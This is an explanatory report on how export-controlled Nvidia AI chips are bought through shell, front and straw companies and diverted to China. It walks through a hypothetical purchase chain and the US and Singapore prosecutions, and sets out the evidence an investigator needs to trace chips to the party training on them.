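# Shell companies and hidden ownership in covert AI chip procurement

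## What does it take to trace an AI chip to the party training on it?

Covert AI chip procurement means buying export-controlled AI chips through companies or people who conceal whom the chips are for. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. Since 2024, investigators in the United States and Singapore have pursued networks they accuse of buying such chips, mostly Nvidia's, through intermediary companies and reselling them through third countries. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of the rest has only been alleged.

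To enforce its rules, an export-control agency has to track chips past the first buyer. Any future body that enforced an international limit on AI training would have to track them further, to the party training models on them. That party may be several companies and two or three countries away from the buyer named on the invoice.

### The chips and how companies sell them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games and which Nvidia, the largest seller, has since redesigned for data centres. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users takes the same sort of chip. The most important chips here are Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200. Both have civilian and military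 uses, according to *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice.

A single accelerator is of little use. Server builders typically mount eight in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and training a large model can take thousands of chips wired together. The newest systems fill whole racks. In its results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the operators already running racks of its latest platform. Hardware on this scale is easier to trace because it is heavy, carries serial numbers and needs a building with a lot of electric power.

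Sales are harder to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers buying from Nvidia, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers that supply resellers and rarely deal with the final customer. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but the resellers are numerous small firms spread around the world.

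The supply chain has few companies at the top and very many at the bottom. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%. But a direct customer is often not the user. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for that year, counts distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators as direct customers, alongside cloud providers and AI model makers. Nvidia can only estimate where some of the end customers are. It attributes about 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe. An investigator has to locate particular machines, which such estimates don't do.

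The chain continues after delivery. A data centre's operator may own the building and rent floor space to whoever owns the servers. That owner may then rent computing time to cloud tenants over the internet.

A hypothetical purchase shows how long the supply chain can get. In mid-2024, a Singapore company called Quillfish Trading orders 64 servers with eight H100s each, or 512 chips in all, for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The chips are sold four times, first by Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a local reseller and finally Quillfish. Each seller may have dealt only with the next company in the chain.

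### US controls on exports to China

Whether that order needed a US export licence depended on who Quillfish was and where the servers were going. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. New rules took effect on 17 November 2023. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS kept the China-wide requirement, changed the performance thresholds that decide which chips it covers, and added a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buying company has its headquarters.

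Where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters matters for tracing because it can determine whether a sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that a seller needs a licence, wherever the buyer is located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it usually refused them.

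For buyers without a Chinese parent, whether a licence was needed depended on the destination. BIS required licences for shipments to certain groups of countries, which did not include Malaysia or Singapore. A Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could therefore buy H100s for use in its own country without a licence. The Biden administration tried to change this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS answered part of that question only in May 2026, with the guidance on headquarters.

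On its face, Quillfish's order needed no licence, but only as long as the servers stayed in Johor and what Quillfish said about itself was true. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign resellers are also liable under the EAR, because US jurisdiction follows the goods. Sending the servers on from Johor to China would have required a licence, whoever owned them by then.

A dishonest buyer has a reason to look like Quillfish. In a criminal complaint made public in December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that associates of Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, obtained Nvidia chips by falsely claiming that the chips were for customers in the United States or in third countries that needed no licence.

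Nvidia had designed weaker chips for China that stayed within US export limits. In 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence even for one of these, the H20. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the resulting excess stock and purchase commitments.

The US then partly reversed its policy. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* puts the US government's cut at 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200,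 AMD's equivalent chip, and weaker products.

The new policy sets fairly heavy conditions. A maker's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The applicant must also list any remote end users, meaning customers who would use the chips over a network, who are located in China or seven other places or have an ultimate parent there. The policy covers only exports from the United States to end users inside China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips re-exported to China from a third country, and for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place like Malaysia. Moving Quillfish's servers from Johor to China would therefore still require a licence, which BIS would be unlikely to grant.

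It is uncertain how many chips have reached China through this legal route. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A Commerce official testified in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). As of December 2026, H200 sales to China are still permitted, but Nvidia is not making them.

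The latest rule change would have covered Quillfish's order. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Sellers also need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. No such requirement was in force when the conduct took place in 2024 and 2025.

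### The parties to the purchase

Suppose Quillfish has no staff, no website and no premises beyond an address at a firm that registers companies for a fee. It is then a shell company, which is a registered company with little or no business, staff or premises of its own. Shell companies are legal, and people use many of them for ordinary purposes such as owning a building or a patent.

Quillfish is also buying for somebody else without telling the reseller. That makes it a straw purchaser, a person or company that buys in its own name for an undisclosed buyer. Quillfish fits both terms, but they describe different things. A company is a shell because of what it lacks, while anyone can be a straw purchaser in a particular deal, including a thriving electronics dealer or a private individual with a credit card.

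The undisclosed buyer is Brackwater Data, a hosting company in Johor with eleven employees that runs websites for local shops. It wants the servers for a customer it is hiding, and its hosting business provides an innocent explanation for the deliveries and the electricity bill. Brackwater is a front company, meaning that its visible business conceals whom it acts for. Fronts are harder to spot than shells like Quillfish, whose address would raise doubts in anyone who visited. A visitor to Brackwater would find an ordinary business and probably leave reassured.

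Quillfish's entry in the company register lists the same man as its only director and only shareholder. He is a clerk at the registration firm and serves as a nominee, a director or shareholder on record who acts on someone else's instructions. His instructions come from a businessman in Kuala Lumpur, who put up the money for Quillfish and also owns Brackwater. The businessman is the beneficial owner of both, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on record. Because a beneficial owner must be a natural person, a search that finds a holding company as the registered shareholder has to continue until it identifies the person who owns or controls that holding company.

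The exporter has listed Quillfish on the export papers as the ultimate consignee, the party named as the final recipient of the goods abroad. Somebody fills in that name before the goods move, and that person may be lying or may have been lied to. The end user, here Brackwater, is the party that actually receives and uses the goods. People outside the trade tend to confuse the two terms because in an honest sale they often refer to the same company.

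Brackwater plugs in the servers and rents the computing time to an AI developer headquartered in China, which uses it to train a language model. This developer is the final trainer, meaning the party that trains its AI models on the chips, whether or not it owns or holds them. Its name does not appear on any of the invoices, company records or shipping documents.

### Five questions

To trace the 512 chips to that developer, an investigator has to answer five questions, and different people keep the evidence for each.

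| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chip? | Purchase orders, invoices, payments | Sellers and banks |
| Who owns the buyer? | Company filings, shareholder agreements, the source of the money | Registrars, company-formation firms, banks |
| Where is the chip? | Shipping documents, serial numbers checked on site, technical location signals | Carriers, inspectors, the chip's maker |
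| Who holds it? | Leases, access lists, equipment inventories | The data-centre operator and its tenants |
| Who trains on it? | Rental contracts, customer accounts, logs of computing jobs | Whoever runs the servers |

Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks more coarsely, into checks on location, end user and end use. Their end-user group covers anyone who acquires computing power or gets access to it. That is adequate for an honest sale, but in Quillfish's case the acquirer, its owner, the holder of the machines and the party with access to them are four different parties. A check on one can find no problem while the others go unexamined.

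An investigator who starts from Nvidia has to go through the server builder, the distributor and the reseller, each of which has its own records and may be subject to a different country's privacy law. The reseller can immediately identify the buyer from an invoice and a matching bank transfer, both genuine, but that buyer is Quillfish, a shell company.

Quillfish's ownership has been decisive under US law since November 2023, because the licence requirement applies to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. An investigator who reads the register finds the clerk, but suppose bank records then lead to the businessman in Kuala Lumpur. He is Malaysian, none of his companies has a Chinese parent, and he is not on the Entity List, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign parties to which controlled goods may not go without a licence. (BIS's *Extension of the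 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps a rule that would extend such controls to affiliates of listed companies suspended until 10 January 2027.) The investigator has found the real owner, and the result looks reassuring, but it doesn't show where the servers went.

An inspector therefore drives to the data centre in Johor and counts 40 of the 64 servers. The other 24 left for Shenzhen three weeks after they arrived. This is diversion, the movement of goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or authorised. Sending them through Malaysia is transshipment, which is lawful in ordinary trade. The inspector would notice that servers were missing only if they knew how many to expect. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about real inspections, and add that the export records BIS holds show cumulative shipments, not what a site contains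 today. A location is also true only of one machine on one date, so the 40 servers found in Johor could be gone a week later.

Finding the 40 servers in a particular hall does not establish who holds them. The hall belongs to a data-centre operator that rents floor space and power to dozens of tenants. Its lease for that corner is with Brackwater, a name that has not yet appeared in the invoices or Quillfish's file. The 24 servers in Shenzhen are harder to trace because the last document is a waybill to a freight forwarder's warehouse, so the investigator knows the city but not who has the machines.

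The last step is to find out who is training on the chips. Brackwater controls 320 chips in Johor and could be using them itself, renting them to fifty small customers or renting them all to one. Only its contracts and computer logs would show which, and the customer's account may be in yet another company's name. BIS now tries to find this out before the chips ship by requiring applicants for H200 licences to list remote users. Quillfish's 2024 order involved no licence application, so nobody compiled such a list.

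Tracing from the developer back to the chips also leaves gaps. If the Chinese developer announced that it had trained a model on 320 H100s, nobody could tell from the announcement whether it owned or rented them, or whether they came through Quillfish or a lawful purchase. Investigators can sometimes skip a step, though, because a reliable technical signal of the chips' location would have exposed the move to Shenzhen even if nobody had heard of the clerk or the businessman.

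How much investigators need to trace depends on their purpose. A prosecutor can convict a smuggler by proving false paperwork or an unlicensed export, without establishing who used the chips. When the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the chips had gone to China, Hong Kong and other destinations, but not whose models they trained. A body enforcing a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI model, would above all need to know whose models the chips trained.

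## How were companies used to hide the buyer in the US prosecutions?

Since 2025, US prosecutors have accused several groups of buying Nvidia chips for customers in China under false pretences. The purchases were often made through real companies with real owners. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, had founded his company, so an accurate ownership register would have correctly named him, but it would not have shown whose money he was spending or where the chips were going next.

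The reliability of each account depends on the type of court document it comes from. In a criminal complaint, a federal agent swears to the facts that justify an arrest. A grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side, approves an indictment. A defendant who signs a plea agreement admits the facts in it. Hsu signed a plea agreement, so the account of his purchases is the most reliable one available, while most of the rest is alleged.

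### Hao Global's purchases

In Operation Gatekeeper, Houston prosecutors investigated a network that bought chips inside the United States and sent them to China. Hsu's company, Hao Global LLC, did much of the buying. Hsu set it up in November 2014 but left it idle until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local report based on court papers. Hsu then began ordering export-controlled chips from a vacant office suite. At a news conference covered by the public broadcaster KEDT (2025), US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

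Hao Global was both a shell company and a straw purchaser. It was nearly ten years old, so a seller who checked only its registration date would have found nothing odd.

That seller was Lenovo, the computer maker headquartered in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, citing the plea agreement, reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. The first deal, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, for a total of $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a Shenzhen company that the court papers do not name.

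Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, according to Covering Katy News. In November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect them, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier took the goods to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The magazine found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so Hsu could keep the transaction outside the licensing system by lying about the end user, without using a foreign company to make the purchase.

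The payments reveal more about the buyer than the purchase papers do. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that companies in China sent Hsu business leads and that the money arrived through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice says more than $50 million of it came from China.

Two transfers show the arrangement. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo exactly $1.5 million as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which would carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Anyone who saw both transfers would have had good reason to ask whether Fortune Global was the customer, but Lenovo received only the second payment, and Hsu told it that the end user was an AI company in Thailand.

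Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions. BIS agents stopped the first batch of 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. (Covering Katy News reports 32 chips, but 32 baseboards, with up to 256 chips, fits the order better.) According to CyberScoop, the shipment had incorrect and misclassified shipping information.

On 14 March, 18 days after the Atlanta detention, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at its supplier's distribution centre, and this time the chips went to a warehouse in New York. This account comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit against another defendant, Benlin Yuan. The affidavit replaces most company names with labels such as "Houston Company-1", but the details match Hao Global's. Fox does not say whether the supplier had heard about the detention, or whether agents were already watching Hsu and chose to let the purchase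 go ahead.

The sums in the case measure different things. The widely reported $160 million covers everything Hsu exported or tried to export. Fox puts the company's purchases at $60 million or more, while Covering Katy News says it paid $53 million and reports a prosecution estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. By that estimate, more than two-thirds of the $160 million worth never arrived. The first deal accounts for only $10.8 million of what did. If Atlanta was Hsu's second attempt, as The Wire China reports, most of the chips that reached China left after agents had already detained one of his shipments.

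Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The policy change did not help Hsu. Elly Rostoum, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department still had to prosecute violations of the laws in force when they were committed. A legal sale would also have left a licence application naming the recipient, but investigators had to use bank transfers to work out who received Hao Global's goods.

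### The New Jersey warehouse

Hao Global was one of several suppliers to the network. Prosecutors have charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over chips that passed through warehouses around New York. Both have pleaded not guilty.

The Wire China identifies Gong's Brooklyn company as BeiBei Business Tech, which provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. O'Neill's (2025) affidavit against Gong, in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that Gong hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere else. One worker told agents that he had done this for Gong four or five times. He said that Gong never explained why, but he suspected "it was not a good thing".

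The export papers for such goods named a company with even less substance than Hao Global. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations describing goods bound for an air freight facility near Toronto airport as "adapters" that needed no licence. The exporter of record was a company in Colorado. Agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity. The contact person on the documents worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

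Agents also found a bill of lading, the carrier's record of a shipment, for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". The Colorado company had sold these to a logistics company in Hong Kong, which the bill listed as the ultimate consignee. O'Neill believes that the pieces were Nvidia GPUs, though agents had only the documents as evidence. If so, the bill of lading named the real customer but disguised the goods, while the declarations filed with the government, which described adapters going to Canada, disguised both the goods and their destination. Hsu's dealings with Lenovo, by contrast, had involved an accurate description of the goods and a false customer.

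Agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025. A representative of the logistics firm that leased it told them its orders from a Chinese logistics company gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. An undercover agent visited two days later and watched two workers relabelling Nvidia baseboards. One worker said the new labels were for "export purposes". Agents took the goods away the next day.

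They found almost no paperwork. The only invoice listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, for delivery to Australia. Two bills of lading listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. Members of the network later circulated a document in which they noted that a batch of 100 H200 cards belonged to "another owner" and that they could not explain it. So the warehouse seems to have handled chips from more than one supplier for more than one customer, and identifying the buyer of one pallet would not have identified the buyer of another.

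The people waiting for the goods thought that the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Fox alleges that Yuan organised the inspection and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. At least four of the six inspectors worked for Yuan, who runs a data-centre services company in Virginia. The Wire China identifies the company as Asiacom Americas, a subsidiary of a Beijing company whose clients include Alibaba and ByteDance.

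They opened the boxes on 27 May while agents watched. The $1 million then went to a bank account that the US government had set up. Three lorries arrived the next morning to collect the goods, but BIS formally detained the goods. These included 91 H200 baseboards, containing 728 chips, and A100 equipment, and agents valued everything at about $30.3 million.

Investigators learned from the ruse who wanted the chips back, which the invoices had not shown. The group chat about recovering the chips included people whom Fox links to the Hong Kong logistics company, the Shenzhen technology company and Asiacom's parent in Beijing. Even then, the man negotiating the ransom arranged for a US company to send the money and asked for a fake invoice to justify the payment.

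After BIS sent a detention notice, someone had to come forward as the owner of the chips. In June the group circulated a document that weighed two stories. Yuan's company could claim to have bought the goods from a second Colorado company or from a company in Singapore. The network had used the Colorado company's name to ship goods and claim them back, but the document described the company as "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". Naming the Singapore company was also risky, because it might lead BIS to that company's bank-transfer records.

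After the detention, Yuan wrote that the group needed to work out its answer "based on the facts", and in June he warned that altered documents would look obvious. Fox concludes from the warning that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer, but a jury might also see reluctance to go along in the messages. The complaint alleges that he joined the conspiracy around 21 May, eight days after agents first removed the goods, although a conspiracy charge does not require the plan to succeed.

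A smaller shipment, of 85 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) worth about $663,000 in total, involved several companies. A Singapore company bought the chips from the Massachusetts retailer and shipped them under the name of the second Colorado company, using the address of Yuan's company in Virginia. The packing slip listed a German company as the recipient. The Shenzhen employee named on the Canadian export papers had registered that company at a German consulate in China. After agents visited the warehouse holding the shipment, new documents listed a company in Taipei as the recipient.

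Six companies appear in the records for those 85 chips. Agents found the shipment without having to work out how the companies were related, because a cooperating employee of Yuan's company told them the chips were in its office. The agents followed the pallet from Virginia to New Jersey and opened it on 10 June.

### Who was the customer in Hong Kong?

The charging papers do not name the customer, a Hong Kong logistics company affiliated with an unnamed technology company in Shenzhen. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that newly filed court documents named the Hong Kong company as Fortune Global, the source of the $1.5 million that Hsu had passed on to Lenovo. In the earlier complaint, O'Neill had replaced the company's name in his translation of a group chat's title but had also printed the original Chinese, in which the name means "good fortune".

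On paper, Wang Lei owns Fortune Global. The Wire China argues that its real controller is Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Someone used a Shengda email address to register Fortune Global's website, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described the company in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. The magazine found no ownership link between the two. Shengda did not respond to the magazine's questions, but its English site and Fortune Global's website went offline after the magazine asked them.

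This evidence suggests control but does not prove ownership. A supplier can be wrong about a customer's corporate structure, and companies that work closely together sometimes share staff and email accounts. The complaints are still consistent with the magazine's account. According to Fox, public financial records describe the Hong Kong company as part of the Shenzhen company's corporate network, and one man acted for both.

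Even if Shengda controls Fortune Global, it may not have wanted the chips for itself. The U.S. Department of Justice called the Shenzhen firm a "China-based AI technology company", which could suggest that it develops AI models. Fox describes it more specifically as a supplier of AI equipment that also handles import and export declarations. Such a business would normally pass the chips on to a client. Fox calls the Hong Kong company the "ultimate customer" for certain GPUs, but neither he nor O'Neill says who was going to run them.

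### Janford Realtor

The buyer in the Tampa case, Janford Realtor LLC, claimed to be a real-estate company. Prosecutors say that it never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). They allege that it bought GPUs bound for China.

In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced conspiracy charges against four people living in the United States: Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Cham Li of San Leandro, California, and Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Ho and Li ran Janford and collected $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. John Eisenberg, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, accused the group of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and misleading U.S. authorities".

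Prosecutors described four planned exports, according to The Edge Singapore. The first two took 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which Particle.news' *DOJ Charges Four in Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* lists as 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

The $3.89 million roughly matches the value of the completed exports. Agents in the Houston case valued the 85 A100s at about $7,800 each, and at that price 400 would be worth a little over $3.1 million. That would leave some money over, but hardly enough for ten supercomputers as well. The comparison is rough because A100s come in several versions and prices change.

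The larger difference from Houston is the supplier's role. Hsu had to deceive Lenovo's compliance staff. Fortune (2025) reports that the Tampa indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of an unnamed distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If the charges against him hold, one of the conspirators ran the kind of business that is supposed to ask who the customer is, so asking buyers better questions would have made little difference.

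Prosecutors have described a similar use of Thailand in a case against Zheng, Kelly and English. The Daily Signal reports that the three allegedly named Thai companies as the purchasers of servers that were really for China. They allegedly tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million. That is more than Hsu tried to buy over eight months. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, the would-be buyers failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. This is Nvidia's own account, but it suggests that an unfamiliar purchaser placing a very large order can attract questions that a smaller order avoids.

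### Two companies near Los Angeles

In 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, with illegally exporting chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* puts the chips' value at tens of millions of dollars. Freifeld of Reuters reports that their company, ALX Solutions, in the suburb of El Monte, was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States began requiring licences for such chips. A seller could have checked the founding date in a minute, but the timing does not prove wrongdoing, since many people start electronics companies. The same check on Hao Global would have been reassuring.

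ALX allegedly shipped chips to countries where the exports needed no licence. Export records show at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. EconoTimes reports that the papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labelled a shipment of H100s in December 2024. US customs officers might have had no grounds to object to the other shipments, because the alleged deception concerned what would happen after the goods reached Southeast Asia.

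The newest case is also much larger. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Dennis identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and reports a route from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur to China and $176 million in wire payments.

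A computer company can order GPUs without raising the questions that an order from a property company would. If Earthmade also had genuine customers, it was a front company, not a shell.

Lui's case is also unusual because an official has said who received the servers. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said that Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government". If prosecutors can prove that, they will have traced the servers further along the chain than prosecutors did in Houston. But Rozhavsky made the remark in a press release and did not name a ministry, laboratory or military unit. The same release summarises the indictment as a charge of smuggling servers to China. Until evidence comes out in court, his remark is only a lead about the end user.

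### How far the investigators got

By December 2026 the US cases had reached different stages. On 1 December, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five of them, including the Department of Justice's case over diverted Super Micro servers. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not say which case the ruling came from or who had received the judgments. Judgments can follow guilty pleas as well as trials, so they do not necessarily mean that a jury has convicted anyone.

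Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations. Covering Katy News reported that he had agreed to cooperate in the hope of a shorter sentence. EconoTimes does not report a sentence. Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on them in early 2026. The allegations about Janford, ALX and Earthmade remain unproven.

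The table compares the cases on the five questions an investigator has to answer to trace a chip. The New Jersey goods have their own column because agents recovered them before export.

| | Hao Global | New Jersey warehouse goods | Janford Realtor | ALX Solutions | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bought the chip?** | Hao Global, for two Chinese companies (admitted) | Several companies; the Hong Kong logistics company was allegedly the customer for some | Janford, for buyers in China (alleged) | ALX was the exporter (alleged) | Earthmade was the exporter (alleged) |
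| **Who owns the buyer?** | Hsu | Disputed for Fortune Global: Wang Lei on paper, possibly Shengda in practice | Ho and Li ran it (alleged) | Geng and Yang (alleged) | Lui |
| **Where is the chip?** | About $50 million worth in China, by prosecutors' estimate; one batch stopped in Atlanta | Detained in the United States | 400 A100s in China (alleged); two exports stopped | China (alleged) | China (alleged) |
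| **Who holds it?** | Unknown | US government | Unknown | Unknown | "The Chinese government", according to an FBI official |
| **Who trains on it?** | Unknown | Nobody, while detained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Basis** | Guilty pleas | Complaints; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Indictment | Complaint | Indictment |

The Houston papers give the clearest account of how investigators uncovered the scheme. Agents stopped goods in Atlanta that had bad shipping information. They learned of the New Jersey warehouse from a person whom the complaints do not identify. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, told The Wire China that somebody had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart", and argued for paying whistleblowers. After that, agents relied heavily on people, including the logistics firm's representative, a worker who had changed the labels, the undercover agent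 and the employee at Yuan's company.

The bank transfers helped establish whom Hsu was buying for, but the Houston papers do not suggest that a bank alerted the authorities. In the ALX case, prosecutors have pointed to export records. They have said less about what first drew their attention to Janford or Earthmade, although Rozhavsky thanked private-sector partners for help with the Earthmade investigation.

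None of the known leads came from a company register. In Houston, agents looked into the first Colorado company only after finding its name on export filings, and they learned more from visiting its address than from its registration. The filings had been in a government database since 12 March 2025, and each described "adapters" bound for the same air freight facility in Canada. Agents searched for them in May, after the warehouse gave them the shipping company's name.

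## What have Singapore's server fraud prosecutions established?

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), police were investigating 22 people and companies. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February.

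By December 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, but no court had reached a verdict, so the allegations remain unproven. The charges show how a country that does not enforce US export controls can still prosecute people who allegedly lied to obtain controlled chips.

Police allege that executives of a technology group called Aperia misled three server makers about who would use the machines. Police also allege that Li Ming, a Chinese national, misled one of those makers about a different company, Luxuriate Your Life. They have not said that Li and the Aperia executives worked together.

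### Aperia's statements to its suppliers

Alan Wei Zhaolun was Aperia's chief executive and Aaron Woon Guo Jie its head of sales. Prosecutors charged both men in February 2025 and identified the suppliers as Dell and Super Micro a week later. The charge sheets, which Lok and Kok quote in *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, allege that the two falsely promised that the goods would not go to anyone but the authorised recipients.

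Prosecutors charged the finance chief, Jenny Lim, more than a year later, on 2 April 2026. She allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

The case grew again in July, when the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added a third supplier, Asus, and dated the alleged lies from November 2023 to February 2025. Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud charges each, and three Aperia companies face eight between them. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports five against Aperia International, two against Aperia Cloud Services (II) and one against A-Speed Infotech.

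Aperia looks like an established business rather than a shell company. The Edge Singapore reports that Wei owned or helped to manage at least 15 firms and had spent more than two decades building businesses in Asia. If the allegations are true, Aperia acted as a straw purchaser.

In March 2025, prosecutors told the court that Wei's and Woon's cases involved about US$250 million and Li's about US$140 million (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). The total, about US$390 million, is more than twice the value of the chips that Hsu exported or tried to export from the United States. Prosecutors also said they believed that Wei had received a dividend of at least S$10 million and Woon a bonus of at least S$1 million from a company in the case.

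Prosecutors now accuse Wei of putting more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. Those proceeds equal about 12% of the US$250 million, which suggests that Aperia's customers paid well above the suppliers' prices. The comparison is rough because prosecutors gave the US$250 million figure before they added Asus and the later charges. Police have barred Wei from selling the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Woon and Lim each face a money-laundering charge over about S$1 million.

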